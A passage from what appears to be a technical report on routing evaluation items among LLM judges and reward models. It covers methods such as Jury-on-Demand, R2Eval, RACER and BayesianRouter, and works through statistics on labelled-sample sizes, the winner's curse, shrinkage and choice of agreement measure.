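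The large gain on RAG completeness may be partly an artefact of answer length. The datasets had no human scores for completeness, so the researchers gave reference answers the top score and made worse ones by deleting sentences. Shorter answers therefore tended to have lower correct scores. If one judge always gave 0 and another always gave 2, a router could match the reference scores well by learning to call the first for short answers and the second for long ones, even though both judges would be useless. The researchers could have checked for this by training a model to predict the score from the text measurements alone. Their fitted panel used only the judges' scores, so it didn't have answer length as an input.

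Even on RAG completeness, the gain was very small on one of the three datasets. On QASPER, which has questions about research papers, Jury-on-Demand scored 0.44 and GPT-OSS-120B alone scored 0.43.

The published results also allow a rough comparison with a lookup table that treats each dataset as a domain. Across the 20 combinations of dataset and metric, the average tau is 0.54 for the best fixed judge for each task and metric, 0.57 for the best judge for each dataset, and 0.59 for Jury-on-Demand. A lookup table could therefore have captured up to about two-thirds of the gain over a fixed judge, with one call per item. The true share is probably lower, because this calculation picks the best judge for each dataset using the test results. A router might well recognise the datasets, though, since two of the embedding measurements clearly separated Reddit posts from the other sources of summaries.

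### What the predictors learned

Some of the patterns make sense. On RAG groundedness, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as stronger judges on short answers but much worse on long ones. Short answers were mostly either fully grounded or badly ungrounded, while long ones often had a few unsupported details, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave full marks to too many of the long ones. In one case, it approved an answer about Botswana's flag even though the answer mentioned the Okavango Delta, which wasn't in the retrieved passages. Jury-on-Demand selected this judge less often for long answers and usually chose Gemini 2.5 Flash instead.

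Another judge, Gemma 3 27B, had trouble with very short summaries. It sometimes confused the source with the summary, and it rated one summary complete even though the summary only repeated the opening of a Reddit post. The system seldom selected Gemma for summaries that were short relative to their source. A domain label such as "news" or "relationships" wouldn't have revealed either weakness.

The classifiers were only moderately accurate, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.78. AUC here is the probability that a classifier gives a higher reliability to an item its judge scored accurately than to one it scored inaccurately, so guessing gives 0.5. These figures may exaggerate the classifiers' value for routing. Judges generally did worse on long RAG answers, so a classifier can raise its AUC by recognising long answers, without predicting which judge will do better on the same item, as routing requires.

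The results for different panel sizes (K) suggest that the predictors were better at excluding bad judges than at finding the best one. The researchers left K = 1 out of the main tuning because they considered it equivalent to using a single judge. But a router with K = 1 can pick a different judge for each item, unlike a fixed judge, and it uses the fewest judges per item of any routing method. In a separate experiment that included K = 1, small panels did poorly and the best size was about 5 to 8.

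On summary completeness, using the two judges with the highest predicted reliability gave a tau of 0.43. A plain average of the two judges with the best overall records gave 0.46, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash alone in the main results. Plain averages of the best four or five judges reached 0.48, slightly above Jury-on-Demand's best of 0.47 in that comparison. On RAG groundedness, Jury-on-Demand was ahead at every panel size, with 0.65 against 0.64 for two judges and 0.68 against 0.65 for five. The method also does not account for whether the selected judges make the same mistakes, although the strong judges' scores had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8.

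### New sources and changed judges

A router may learn patterns that hold only in its training data. To test for this, the researchers repeatedly trained Jury-on-Demand with one data source left out and tested it on that source. On RAG relevance, it beat every single judge on all three held-out sources, by 0.02 to 0.03. On the groundedness of summaries, it beat every single judge on three of four sources, by 0.01 to 0.03. On the fourth, SummEval, it scored 0.63, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and a fixed panel of judges each scored 0.68.

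These tests kept the task and metric the same and changed only the source, for example from news articles to messaging conversations. They don't show how well a router trained on news summaries would choose judges for medical advice. An evaluator could test this kind of domain change by training a router only on law and code, then checking whether it still beats the default judge on medicine.

Changes to the judges matter too, because the training labels describe a particular model with particular instructions. When the researchers removed the list of valid scores from the grading prompt, about 30% of scores moved by one point. After they retrained the predictors on the new scores, 3.5 of the 4 selected judges stayed the same on average. Small changes in wording may therefore have little effect on the panels, but a new model version could change a judge much more. *Task-to-Model Optimization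 for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* recommends checking a judge against human labels every quarter and whenever the judge model changes. For a router, a new version of one judge means rerunning that judge on the labelled set and replacing its column in the table.

The reference scores can also be unreliable. In SummEval's relevance ratings, one annotator's tau with the average of all three annotators was 0.88 and another's was 0.41. A router trained only on the second annotator's labels would learn which judges agree with that person.

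### Routing by difficulty and cost

Jury-on-Demand is designed to match human scores as closely as possible, which means paying for several calls per item. Other routers are designed to get verdicts that are nearly as good for less money. *Routing and Reasoned Evaluation with Large Language Models* (Tie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents R2Eval, which chooses judges for each item according to its difficulty, within explicit limits on accuracy, delay and cost.

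Tie and colleagues built six datasets of varying difficulty with human reference assessments. Three cover mathematics, logic and code, and the others cover knowledge, roleplay and writing. Across 19 models, they found that some judges were better at structured reasoning tasks, while others were more efficient or better suited to writing and roleplay. They tested offline routers, which learn from a fixed set of results, and online routers, which adjust while in use. Routing reduced cost and delay considerably compared with fixed choices of judge, and its verdicts stayed close to the human assessments.

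Tie and colleagues also examined the reasoning that judges write before a verdict. How well it matched the outcome varied widely among judges, with systematic mismatches that depended on difficulty. A persuasive explanation is therefore a poor basis for trusting a judge's verdict without a second opinion.

A router with a budget solves a problem of this general form:

maximise Σ_x p̂(j(x), x), subject to Σ_x c(j(x), x) ≤ B

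Here j(x) is the judge chosen for item x, p̂ is its estimated probability of being right, c is the cost of the call and B is the total budget. A standard solution is to choose the judge with the highest p̂(j, x) − λ · c(j, x), where λ is the weight given to cost. The evaluator raises λ until the total cost is within B, and can also subtract a penalty for delay with its own weight.

For example, suppose a small judge costs 1 unit per call and a large one costs 10. The small judge is right on 92% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, and the large judge on 94% and 80%. With λ at 0.01, the small judge scores higher on easy items (0.91 to 0.84) and the large judge on hard ones (0.70 to 0.59). If 30% of items are hard, routing costs 3.7 units per item instead of 10, a saving of 63%, and is right 88.4% of the time, compared with 89.8% for always using the large judge. So a claim that routing keeps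 verdicts close to human assessments at lower cost doesn't imply that routing is more accurate than the strongest judge.

A router can also choose between two modes of the same model. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) presents RACER, which decides whether a Qwen3 judge should reason at length or answer quickly. RACER is trained on records of whether each mode gave the correct verdict and how many tokens it used. The researchers found that reasoning helps a lot on mathematics and code, but helps little on simpler tasks and can even reduce accuracy. A router that skips reasoning where it does harm can therefore be more accurate than a judge that always reasons. In their tests, RACER often matched or exceeded the accuracy of always reasoning, with much less computation.

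RACER also accounts for changes in the mix of items. In the example with two judges, if the share of hard items rose from 30% to 50%, the same rule would cost 5.5 units per item and exceed a budget of 4. RACER therefore seeks a rule that performs well on the least favourable mix within a set distance of the training data. The distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A limit of 0.09 would just cover the change from 30% to 50%. A wider limit protects against larger changes but usually lowers performance if the mix stays the same. Even a wider limit can't protect the router against a kind of item that was absent from the training data.

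A router can also use the first judge's uncertainty to decide when to call a stronger judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, train a model on the signal from a fast reward model and call a strong LLM judge when the reward model is uncertain. This cascade needs no domain labels, but it will miss errors that the reward model makes with confidence.

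### What the router reads

Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, classify model routers by when they select a model, what information they use and how they compute the choice. The routers for judges differ in similar ways.

| Router | Basis for the choice | What it chooses | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Domain or criterion | One judge | Highest accuracy |
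| Jury-on-Demand, *Who Judges the Judge?* | Length, complexity and topic of the source and answer | Several judges and their weights | Closest match to human scores |
| R2Eval, Tie and colleagues | Difficulty of the item | Judges for each item | Accuracy within limits on cost and delay |
| RACER, *Reasoning Is Not Free* | Predicted benefit of reasoning | Fast or reasoning mode | Accuracy within a budget, even if the items change |
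| Reward model with backup, Xu and colleagues | Uncertainty of the reward model | Whether to call a stronger judge | Better training signal at limited cost |

Only the lookup table routes purely by domain. Jury-on-Demand includes topic among its measurements, but how much topic mattered depended on the task. Removing the embedding measurements, which include topic, did more harm on summary completeness, while removing the length measurements did more harm on RAG groundedness, though all the differences were small.

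A lookup table can work from the question alone, whereas Jury-on-Demand also uses the answer. This helps it predict judge reliability, as the trouble with long answers shows, but can make comparisons between systems unfair. If two assistants answer the same question, one briefly and one at length, the router might send the short answer to a panel that includes the generous Gemini 2.0 Flash and the long one to a stricter panel. Even if each panel were the best available for its answer, the brief assistant would gain an advantage unrelated to quality. An evaluator ranking systems can avoid this by averaging each judge's predicted reliability over all the answers to a question, then using the judges with the highest averages for every answer.

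## Can a router keep learning while it is in use?

A router built once on a labelled set can become outdated when the judges or the items change. To keep learning, it needs feedback on its choices. The most developed examples come from model training, where a router picks the reward model used to choose which of two answers another model is trained to prefer.

### The bandit problem

A router that calls one judge per item gets feedback only on that judge. This makes routing a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who chooses among slot machines and sees only what the chosen machine pays. In the contextual version, the gambler has some information before each choice. For a router, that information is the item to be judged.

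A router that always picks the judge with the best record so far can permanently exclude the best judge. Suppose the team in the invented run has no labelled set. Its router tries each judge once on a medical item, then always picks the one with the best record. Judge B is the best at medicine, with 84% accuracy, but it gets its first item wrong while A or C gets one right. B's success rate is now zero, and the rate of a judge with one success will always stay above zero, so the router never calls B again. This would happen in about 15% of runs.

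The router therefore has to keep trying judges that look worse, even though this produces some worse verdicts. One common method, LinUCB, adds a bonus to each judge's estimated performance, with a larger bonus when the estimate is less certain. Another, Thompson sampling, draws a random performance value for each judge from the range that is plausible given the results so far, then picks the judge with the highest value.

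*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) was the first to apply this to reward models. Its router used LinUCB to choose one of four reward models for each batch of 16 prompts. A Llama 3 8B model trained this way averaged 76.3% on three reasoning benchmarks, against 75.1% with the best single reward model and 74.7% with a random choice for each batch. The router used the Qwen reward model for about half of the mathematics prompts, but chose two others more often for creative writing.

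### How BayesianRouter works

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) identified three weaknesses in LASeR. Prompts in one batch may need different reward models, LinUCB often settled on one model after a few batches, and the router starts with no knowledge of the models' strengths. Wu and Lu's method, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of answers and starts from what it has learned offline.

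The offline part uses 50,402 pairs of answers labelled with human preferences. Wu and Lu ran four small reward models on every pair and recorded which ones agreed with the humans. A small language model turns the prompt and both answers into a list of numbers, h, which doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Each reward model n has a list of weights, Eₙ, and its score on the pair is sₙ = h · Eₙ.

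Training adjusts the scores using pairs on which one reward model was right and another wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn contests into ratings, the probability that model n is the one that is right rather than model k is

P(n beats k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sₙ − sₖ))

For example, this probability is 69% when the scores are 1.2 and 0.4. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the router can't improve simply by recognising pairs that are hard for every model. The separate classifiers in Jury-on-Demand can improve this way, which is a weakness. The router is also trained to predict whether each model is right on each pair, so that it learns from pairs where the models agree as well.

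The online part predicts the feedback, r, that each reward model would earn on a pair:

r = wₙ · h + noise

The router doesn't know the weights wₙ exactly. It represents its belief about them as a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μₙ and covariance Sₙ, and starts with μₙ = Eₙ, the weights from the offline part. For each new pair it draws a set of weights for every reward model and picks the model with the highest wₙ · h. After each batch, it updates its belief about each model using the pairs i that the model labelled:

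Sₙ(new) = [Sₙ⁻¹ + (1/v) Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ]⁻¹

μₙ(new) = Sₙ(new) [Sₙ⁻¹μₙ + (1/v) Σᵢ rᵢhᵢ]

Here v is the noise variance, which Wu and Lu set to 1. They set the initial variance of each weight to 0.02.

Suppose the router uses a single feature, h, which equals 2 for a new pair, and the mean weights are 0.30 for reward model P and 0.25 for reward model Q. The expected feedback is then 0.60 for P and 0.50 for Q. The router draws weights of 0.22 for P and 0.31 for Q, which give predicted feedback of 0.44 and 0.62, so it picks Q. Over repeated draws from the same distributions, it would pick Q about 40% of the time.

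Q then receives feedback of 0.9. Its new variance is 1 / (1/0.02 + 2²) = 1/54, or about 0.0185, and its new mean is (50 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.9) / 54, or about 0.265. Its expected feedback on a similar pair rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the router's estimate for P stays the same. The offline estimate has a weight of 50 and the new pair has a weight of 4, so about a dozen such pairs would count as much as the offline estimate.

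Starting from the offline weights has a drawback, because Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only relative to each other, while the feedback always lies between 0 and 1. If the offline scores for two models are 3 and 2, any feedback will pull down the score of the model the router picks, even if that model is right. Wu and Lu's experiments suggest that starting from the offline weights is still much better than starting without them.

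### Results in training

Wu and Lu used BayesianRouter to train a Llama 3 model. For the first three benchmarks, the table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against its starting version, as judged by GPT-4. For the last two, it gives accuracy.

| Benchmark | Test items | BayesianRouter | Offline part only | Online part only | Best single reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
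| AlpacaEval-2 | 805 | 63.23 | 61.61 | 60.99 | 61.86 | 60.75 |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 58.75 | 57.50 | 53.75 | 56.25 | 53.75 |
| Chat-Arena-Hard | 500 | 66.20 | 64.40 | 63.20 | 64.80 | 63.40 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1,319 | 75.66 | 74.68 | 74.37 | 74.53 | 74.22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2,809 | 57.39 | 56.85 | 56.64 | 57.03 | 56.71 |

BayesianRouter came first on all five, and it called one reward model per pair, while majority voting called four. But its leads over the best single reward model are small. On AlpacaEval-2 it leads by 1.4 points, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points if the two results are independent. Its 2.5-point lead on MT-Bench amounts to two conversations. Coming first five times is better evidence than any single result, but the five scores for each training method aren't fully independent.

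The online part alone did worse than the best single reward model on every benchmark. An evaluator wouldn't know in advance which model was best, but finding out would work better than relying on a router that learns only from this feedback.

### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

The trained model's scores measure routing indirectly. Wu and Lu also tested directly how often the offline router picked a reward model that agreed with the reference preference. It did so on 90.31% of 1,723 new pairs from HelpSteer3, one of the two datasets used to train the router. The best single reward model agreed with the reference preference on 81.43% of pairs, and majority voting did on 83.17%.

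On 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, which the router hadn't trained on, almost all of this advantage disappeared. The router was right on 87.92% and the best single model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, on 87.65%, a difference of eight pairs. The table shows the results by domain, and its last column shows the best of the four models in each domain, chosen with hindsight.

| Domain | Pairs | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Offline router | Best model in the domain |
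|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 957 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Precise instructions | 282 | 68.4 | 65.6 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics | 372 | 81.2 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| Safety | 1,000 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 97.6 |
| Focus | 328 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 95.7 |
| All | 2,939 | 87.7 | 87.9 | 89.6 |

The router gained 21 pairs over GRM-Llama3.2-3B in mathematics but lost 20 on precise instructions and focus. At least one single model beat it in four of the five domains. A much simpler rule, sending mathematics to Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B and everything else to GRM-Llama3.2-3B, would have been right on 2,609 pairs, compared with 2,584 for the router. This rule relies on hindsight, but mathematics is easy to recognise and the gap between the two models there is large.

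The router may have done so well on familiar data partly because it learned what HelpSteer3's annotators liked. If they preferred detailed answers, for instance, the router could learn to pick whichever reward model favours detail. It would then be acting as an extra judge, with preferences that might not suit other data. Comparing the router with a judge trained on the same 50,402 pairs would help to test this, but Wu and Lu didn't make that comparison.

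Both test sets also exclude pairs that all four reward models got wrong, so an oracle router would score 100%. This makes every method look more accurate than it would be in use. For example, if the excluded pairs made up 10% of the full HelpSteer3 set, including them would lower the router's accuracy from 90.31% to about 81%. The exclusion doesn't change which method got more pairs right.

### What the feedback measures

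Online learning is supposed to help with unfamiliar data, but BayesianRouter's feedback doesn't show whether a reward model was right. It is based on how well the model being trained fits the label that the reward model chose. The loss on a pair is

loss = log(1 + e^−m)

where m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the answer labelled better, relative to the other answer. A lower loss earns the reward model better feedback. The router compares each loss with the average for its batch and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

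Suppose training has wrongly shifted the model towards the healthy-adult dose in the invented medical example, with a strength of 1. The loss is log(1 + e^−1), or 0.31, for a reward model that also favours this dose, and log(1 + e^1), or 1.31, for one that favours the correct dose. The router therefore becomes more likely to use the mistaken reward model and less likely to use the one that could have corrected the error.

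The feedback has some value, because a reasonably good model favours the better answer more often than not, but it is least reliable on the mistakes that training most needs to correct. Nguyen and colleagues, whose router also learns from the training loss, warn that the router may favour a reward model built on the same model as the one being trained, because the two share preferences.

Easy pairs cause another problem because they tend to produce a low loss whichever reward model labels them, and subtracting the batch average doesn't remove differences between pairs in the batch. Wu and Lu tried comparing the loss from the chosen reward model's label on each pair with the average loss from all four models' labels. Without the offline start, this raised the share of correct choices from 85.68% to 87.72%, but it required calling every reward model on every pair. It also still rewards agreement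 with the model in training. A pair has only two possible labels, so the chosen reward model succeeds when its label is the easier one to fit or when all four agree.

To test online learning, Wu and Lu replayed the 2,939 RewardBench 2 pairs as training data and used the known preferences to check the router's choices. Online learning raised accuracy from 87.92% to 88.23%, or nine more pairs judged correctly, which is still below the simple rule for mathematics. Without an offline start, online learning reached 85.68%, better than random choice at 84.48% but worse than always using GRM-Llama3.2-3B. The router saw each pair only once, so it might improve more over a longer run.

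However, correctness isn't necessarily the best feedback for training. Nguyen and colleagues tried rewarding their router when the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one wrong. The trained model's average accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 76.3% when the router learned from the loss. One possible reason is that this feedback is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong. Labels that are easy to learn from may also help training even if they don't identify the most accurate judge, whereas evaluation requires correct verdicts.

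A later system has the same difficulty. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reward models for medical images, detailed descriptions and text in pictures to train a model that answers questions about images. Its router learns from changes in the overall training objective, which depends on much more than one reward model's output. Compared with a fixed router, online learning improved four of six average scores and lowered the other two. With reward models of different designs, the medical score rose from 7.81 to 8.25, while the detailed-description score fell from 7.87 to 7.73.

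### Honest feedback in ordinary evaluation

An evaluation gives the router no training loss to learn from. Agreement with other judges is an easy substitute, but it penalises a judge when it alone is right. On the RewardBench 2 pairs, majority voting was right 85.6% of the time, less often than the best single reward model. When there is no objective check, as for most legal or medical answers, the evaluator needs experts to check some of the verdicts.

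Once an expert has given the correct verdict on an item, the evaluator can run every judge on it and see which were right. The router then learns about all of them, whereas in the bandit problem it would learn only about the one it chose.

This can save a lot of expert time. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, simulated a router choosing among six models to answer 60,000 prompts. They measured its regret, the total quality lost by not choosing the best model each time. Regret was 673 with scores for all six models on 1,000 prompts, and 1,568 with a score for only the chosen model on 20,000 prompts. Scoring six answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes 6,000 grades, but one expert verdict per prompt is enough to grade six judges. When Wei and colleagues scored every model, picking the most informative past prompts to score did no better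 overall than scoring prompts as they arrived.

The evaluator should randomly choose which items experts check. If experts see only the verdicts that users complain about, judges whose mistakes are easy to notice will look worse than judges whose mistakes go unnoticed. Some items can be more likely to be checked than others, as long as the evaluator records each item's probability of being checked and corrects for it.

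Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, give a correction that combines a cheap prediction with occasional checks of the true outcome. For judge routing, it becomes

feedback = p + (c / q)(y − p)

Here p is the predicted chance that the judge is right, q is the probability of an expert check, c is 1 if the check happens and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if the expert finds the judge right and 0 if not. Suppose a proxy gives judge B a 90% chance of being right on medical items, when the true figure is 84%, and experts check one item in ten. The feedback is 0.9 on an unchecked item, 1.9 when a check finds B right and −8.1 when it finds B wrong. These values average 0.84, the true figure, so the proxy's overestimate cancels out. Individual values vary widely, so the router should update its estimates slowly.

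Lee and Kosorok recommend checking more often where the result could change the choice and the prediction is least certain. For judges, that means checking more of the items on which they disagree. When all the judges give the same verdict, a check can't show which judge is best, but some of these items still need checking to find errors that the judges share.

Random checks can also show when the evaluator has enough evidence. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM judges to decide which items humans should label, while giving every item some chance of selection. Its confidence intervals remain valid however inaccurate the judges are, even if the evaluator watches the results and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. On Chatbot Arena data, the method needed about 870 human labels to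 estimate one average to within about five percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

*Cost-Effective Online Contextual Model Selection* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reduced labelling costs further in a setting close to judge routing. Its method chooses among fixed classifiers for each item and requests the true label mainly when it is uncertain. On an image-recognition benchmark, it matched the accuracy of the strongest alternative at less than 10% of the labelling cost. Sorting images is simpler than judging legal advice, so the saving may not carry over.

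*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a recommendation service that regularly checks a single judge. Human raters label about 300 explanations each week, with extra weight on new catalogue items, and the service adds the results to its labelled set. During a large live test, the judge stayed within the range expected of human raters every week, so the team never had to retune it. A router could use the same weekly sample to update its estimates for every judge.

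Repeating a fixed set of items is useful for detecting changes in a judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses items with permanent human labels, so any change in a judge's scores on them must come from the judge. But as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out, these items can't reveal errors that a judge makes only on a new system's answers. Each new version of the tested system therefore needs a new random check.

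Updating the router during a comparison can make the comparison unfair, because different judges may then score the systems. The evaluator can avoid this by collecting expert checks throughout but updating the router only between comparisons.

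## How much labelled evidence does a routing rule need?

The routing table in the invented run depends on three claims: judge A is the best of the three on law, B on medicine and C on code. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a table with ten domains needs evidence for ten claims.

### The cost of one claim

A judge's measured accuracy has a standard error of √(a(1 − a) / n), where a is its true accuracy and n is the number of labelled items. If the true accuracy is 80% and there are 100 items, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the measured accuracy could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Almost every figure in the table for the invented run lies in that range.

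Testing two judges on the same items gives a sharper comparison, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between them. The evaluator needs roughly

n = 7.85 × (q − δ²) / δ²

items, where δ is the true difference in accuracy and q is the share of items on which exactly one of the two judges is right. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the judges differ by 5 points and q is 20%, the evaluator needs about 620 items in that domain. Testing the judges on separate items would take about 1,090 items each.

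Experts may not have to label all 620. When a verdict has only two possible values, such as correct and incorrect, two judges who agree are both right or both wrong, so only the items they disagree on can show which judge is better. The table gives both numbers for q = 20%.

| True difference in accuracy | Items both judges grade | Items experts label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,920 | 780 |
| 3 points | 1,740 | 350 |
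| 5 points | 620 | 124 |
| 7 points | 310 | 63 |
| 10 points | 150 | 30 |

In the invented run, the leader beats the runner-up by 8 points in law, 7 in medicine and 8 in code. An 80% chance of confirming each lead would take about 790 items, and the chance of confirming all three would still be only about 51%. Experts would label only the 30% of items on which at least one of the three judges disagrees with the others, or about 240 items. With 300 labels, experts could grade every answer in the run, so a routing table is worth building only if the evaluator will reuse it.

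Picking a judge takes less evidence than proving that it is better. If two judges differ by 5 points, the better one will score higher on 100 items about 87% of the time. A wrong pick loses 5 points, so the average loss is only about 0.65 points. An evaluator who has to pick one anyway can accept that risk, but 100 items are too few to support a claim that the chosen judge is better.

### Luck in the winning score

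Luck exaggerates the gain from routing in published tables and makes evaluators overrate the judge they choose. Suppose five judges are all 80% accurate and each grades 100 items. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be 84.7% on average, which is 4.7 points too high. If one judge is right and the other wrong on 20% of items for each pair, as in the table above, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average.

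Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. It also cites evidence that this kind of luck can matter as much as real differences when researchers choose between algorithms.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula. Leaving out a term for errors common to all the candidates, it is

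expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates (1.16 for five). If the judges are equally good, h² is zero and the overstatement is the 4.7 points above. If their true accuracies also varied with a standard deviation of 4 points, h² would be 0.5, σ would be 5.7 and the overstatement would be 3.3 points.

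A router that replaces its default judge whenever a specialist scores higher has the same problem. If a specialist is really 4 points worse than the default, and the standard error of the difference is 4 points, the specialist will look better 16% of the time. In those cases, its apparent lead will average about 2 points.

The evaluator can correct the overstatement by choosing judges on one labelled set and measuring the chosen judges on fresh labelled items. The same applies to choosing a grading prompt. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends tuning a judge on items outside the human-labelled study set. If the judge then agrees too little with the human labels, the evaluator should improve it and check it on another held-out set.

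### Adjusting domain scores

Fresh items show how good the chosen judge is, but they don't help to choose a better one. For that, the evaluator can pull each judge's score in a domain towards its overall accuracy, a method statisticians call shrinkage:

adjusted accuracy = w · (accuracy in the domain) + (1 − w) · (overall accuracy)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the domain score, and τ is how much a judge's true accuracy typically varies between domains. With few labelled items, s is large, so the overall score gets most of the weight.

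Suppose judge R is right on 85% of all items and 84% of medical ones, while judge S is right on 77% of all items and 88% of medical ones. An ordinary lookup table would send medical items to S. If τ is 4 points and the overall scores come from large samples, the better choice depends on how many medical items the evaluator has labelled.

| Medical items | w | R, adjusted | S, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
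| 50 | 0.33 | 84.7% | 80.7% |
| 200 | 0.67 | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 400 | 0.80 | 84.2% | 85.8% |

Suppose judge R ranks above judge S overall, but S leads on 50 labelled items from one domain. With so few items, S's lead is more likely to be luck than a real reversal of the overall ranking, so the router should use R. It should switch to S only if the lead persists beyond 200 items.

The evaluator can estimate τ from the table of results. If judges' domain scores vary around their overall scores by 7 points, and sampling error alone would produce 5.7, then the estimate is √(7² − 5.7²), or about 4. If some domains are harder for every judge, the evaluator should subtract each domain's average score first. If the scores vary no more than they would from sampling error alone, the estimate is zero and the method sends every domain to the judge with the best overall accuracy. The estimate is rough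 when there are only three or four domains.

### The cost of misrouting

Even a correct table helps only if items reach the right judge. Suppose the right specialist for an item scores 88%, a wrongly chosen judge 70% and a generalist 84%. Routing does better than the generalist only while the share of misrouted items is below

(88 − 84) / (88 − 70) = 22%

The margin is much thinner when the specialist's advantage is small. With a specialist at 86%, the limit falls to 12.5%, and at 85% it falls to under 7%. Evidence on leading judges suggests that routing by subject gains zero to two points, so an evaluator using such judges can tolerate few routing mistakes.

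A test on 100 items will almost never rank a judge with 70% accuracy above one with 88%, and choosing the worse of two judges with similar accuracy does little harm. Serious mistakes are therefore more likely to come from the domain classifier or an outdated table. On the same figures, the generalist is the better choice if the classifier gives less than a 78% probability that an item belongs to the specialist's domain.

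Checking the classifier is fairly easy, because recognising that a question is about medicine takes less expertise than judging the answer. The check should use items like those the router will handle. BayesianRouter lost almost all its advantage on a new dataset, and Jury-on-Demand kept its lead on most but not all new sources.

### Choosing what to measure

The choice of measure can change which judge ranks highest. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could find faulty items in benchmarks of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. On an English benchmark where about 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, a panel of LLM judges was 95% accurate and a single human judge was 87% accurate. A router that ranked them by accuracy would choose the panel, even though the panel caught only 11% of the faulty pairs and the human caught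 47%.

Measuring how many bad answers a judge catches takes more labels than measuring its accuracy. If 20 of 100 labelled answers are bad and the judge catches half of them, the standard error of the catch rate is 11 percentage points. The evaluator can include more bad answers, but then has to reweight the results to calculate overall accuracy.

*Judge's Verdict* compared 54 judges with three human annotators on 1,994 answers to questions that had reference answers. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 passed a stricter test, which used kappa to check whether each judge agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.82 but failed the kappa test, with a kappa of 0.73 compared with 0.80 among the humans.

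The study concludes that correlation alone isn't enough, but a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same 27 of the 36 judges as the stricter kappa test. In this case, the stricter threshold mattered more than the change of measure. The kappa limit is also somewhat arbitrary. It was one standard deviation of the humans' kappas, estimated from only three pairs of people, and a limit of 1.96 standard deviations would have passed 33 judges. Kappa is still the safer measure, because correlation ignores a constant bias in the scores.

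### High correlations that hide errors at the top

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, often validate a judge by comparing its ranking of whole systems with a human ranking. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) suggests a Kendall's tau of at least 0.9 between the two. A judge can pass that test without being able to rank the best systems. Suppose a judge ranks 20 systems, putting the 15 weakest in the right order and the five best above them in random order. Only ten of the 190 pairs are among the best five, and the judge gets about half of those wrong, so its tau is still about 0.95.

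*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) showed a similar problem in real data. In a 2024 competition, an LLM judge's ranking of 75 search systems had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, so the judge and the humans disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. The judge's top system came fifth in the human ranking. Some of this disagreement may be noise in the human ranking, because people judged only 27 queries and the best systems were close together. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search benchmark, LLM judges had taus of 0.79 to 0.87, and some judges' rankings had several swaps among the top four systems.

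*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) argues that adding weak and varied systems to a test can inflate the correlation. In the paper's experiments, LLM judges had trouble detecting small but statistically significant differences between systems. Evaluators comparing strong assistants should therefore test judges on answers from strong assistants.

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge may not help. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) studied 23 pairs of systems between which humans had a clear preference. For 22 of the pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 reliably matched the human preference with 25 verdicts. Claude Opus did not reliably match it for eight pairs at any sample size tested. The study attributes such failures to bias rather than noise.

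### Replacing an expert

The best judge in a domain may still be too poor to use. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces the alt-test, which checks whether a judge can replace a human annotator. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the LLM judge match the remaining annotators. The judge passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons, after a correction for multiple testing.

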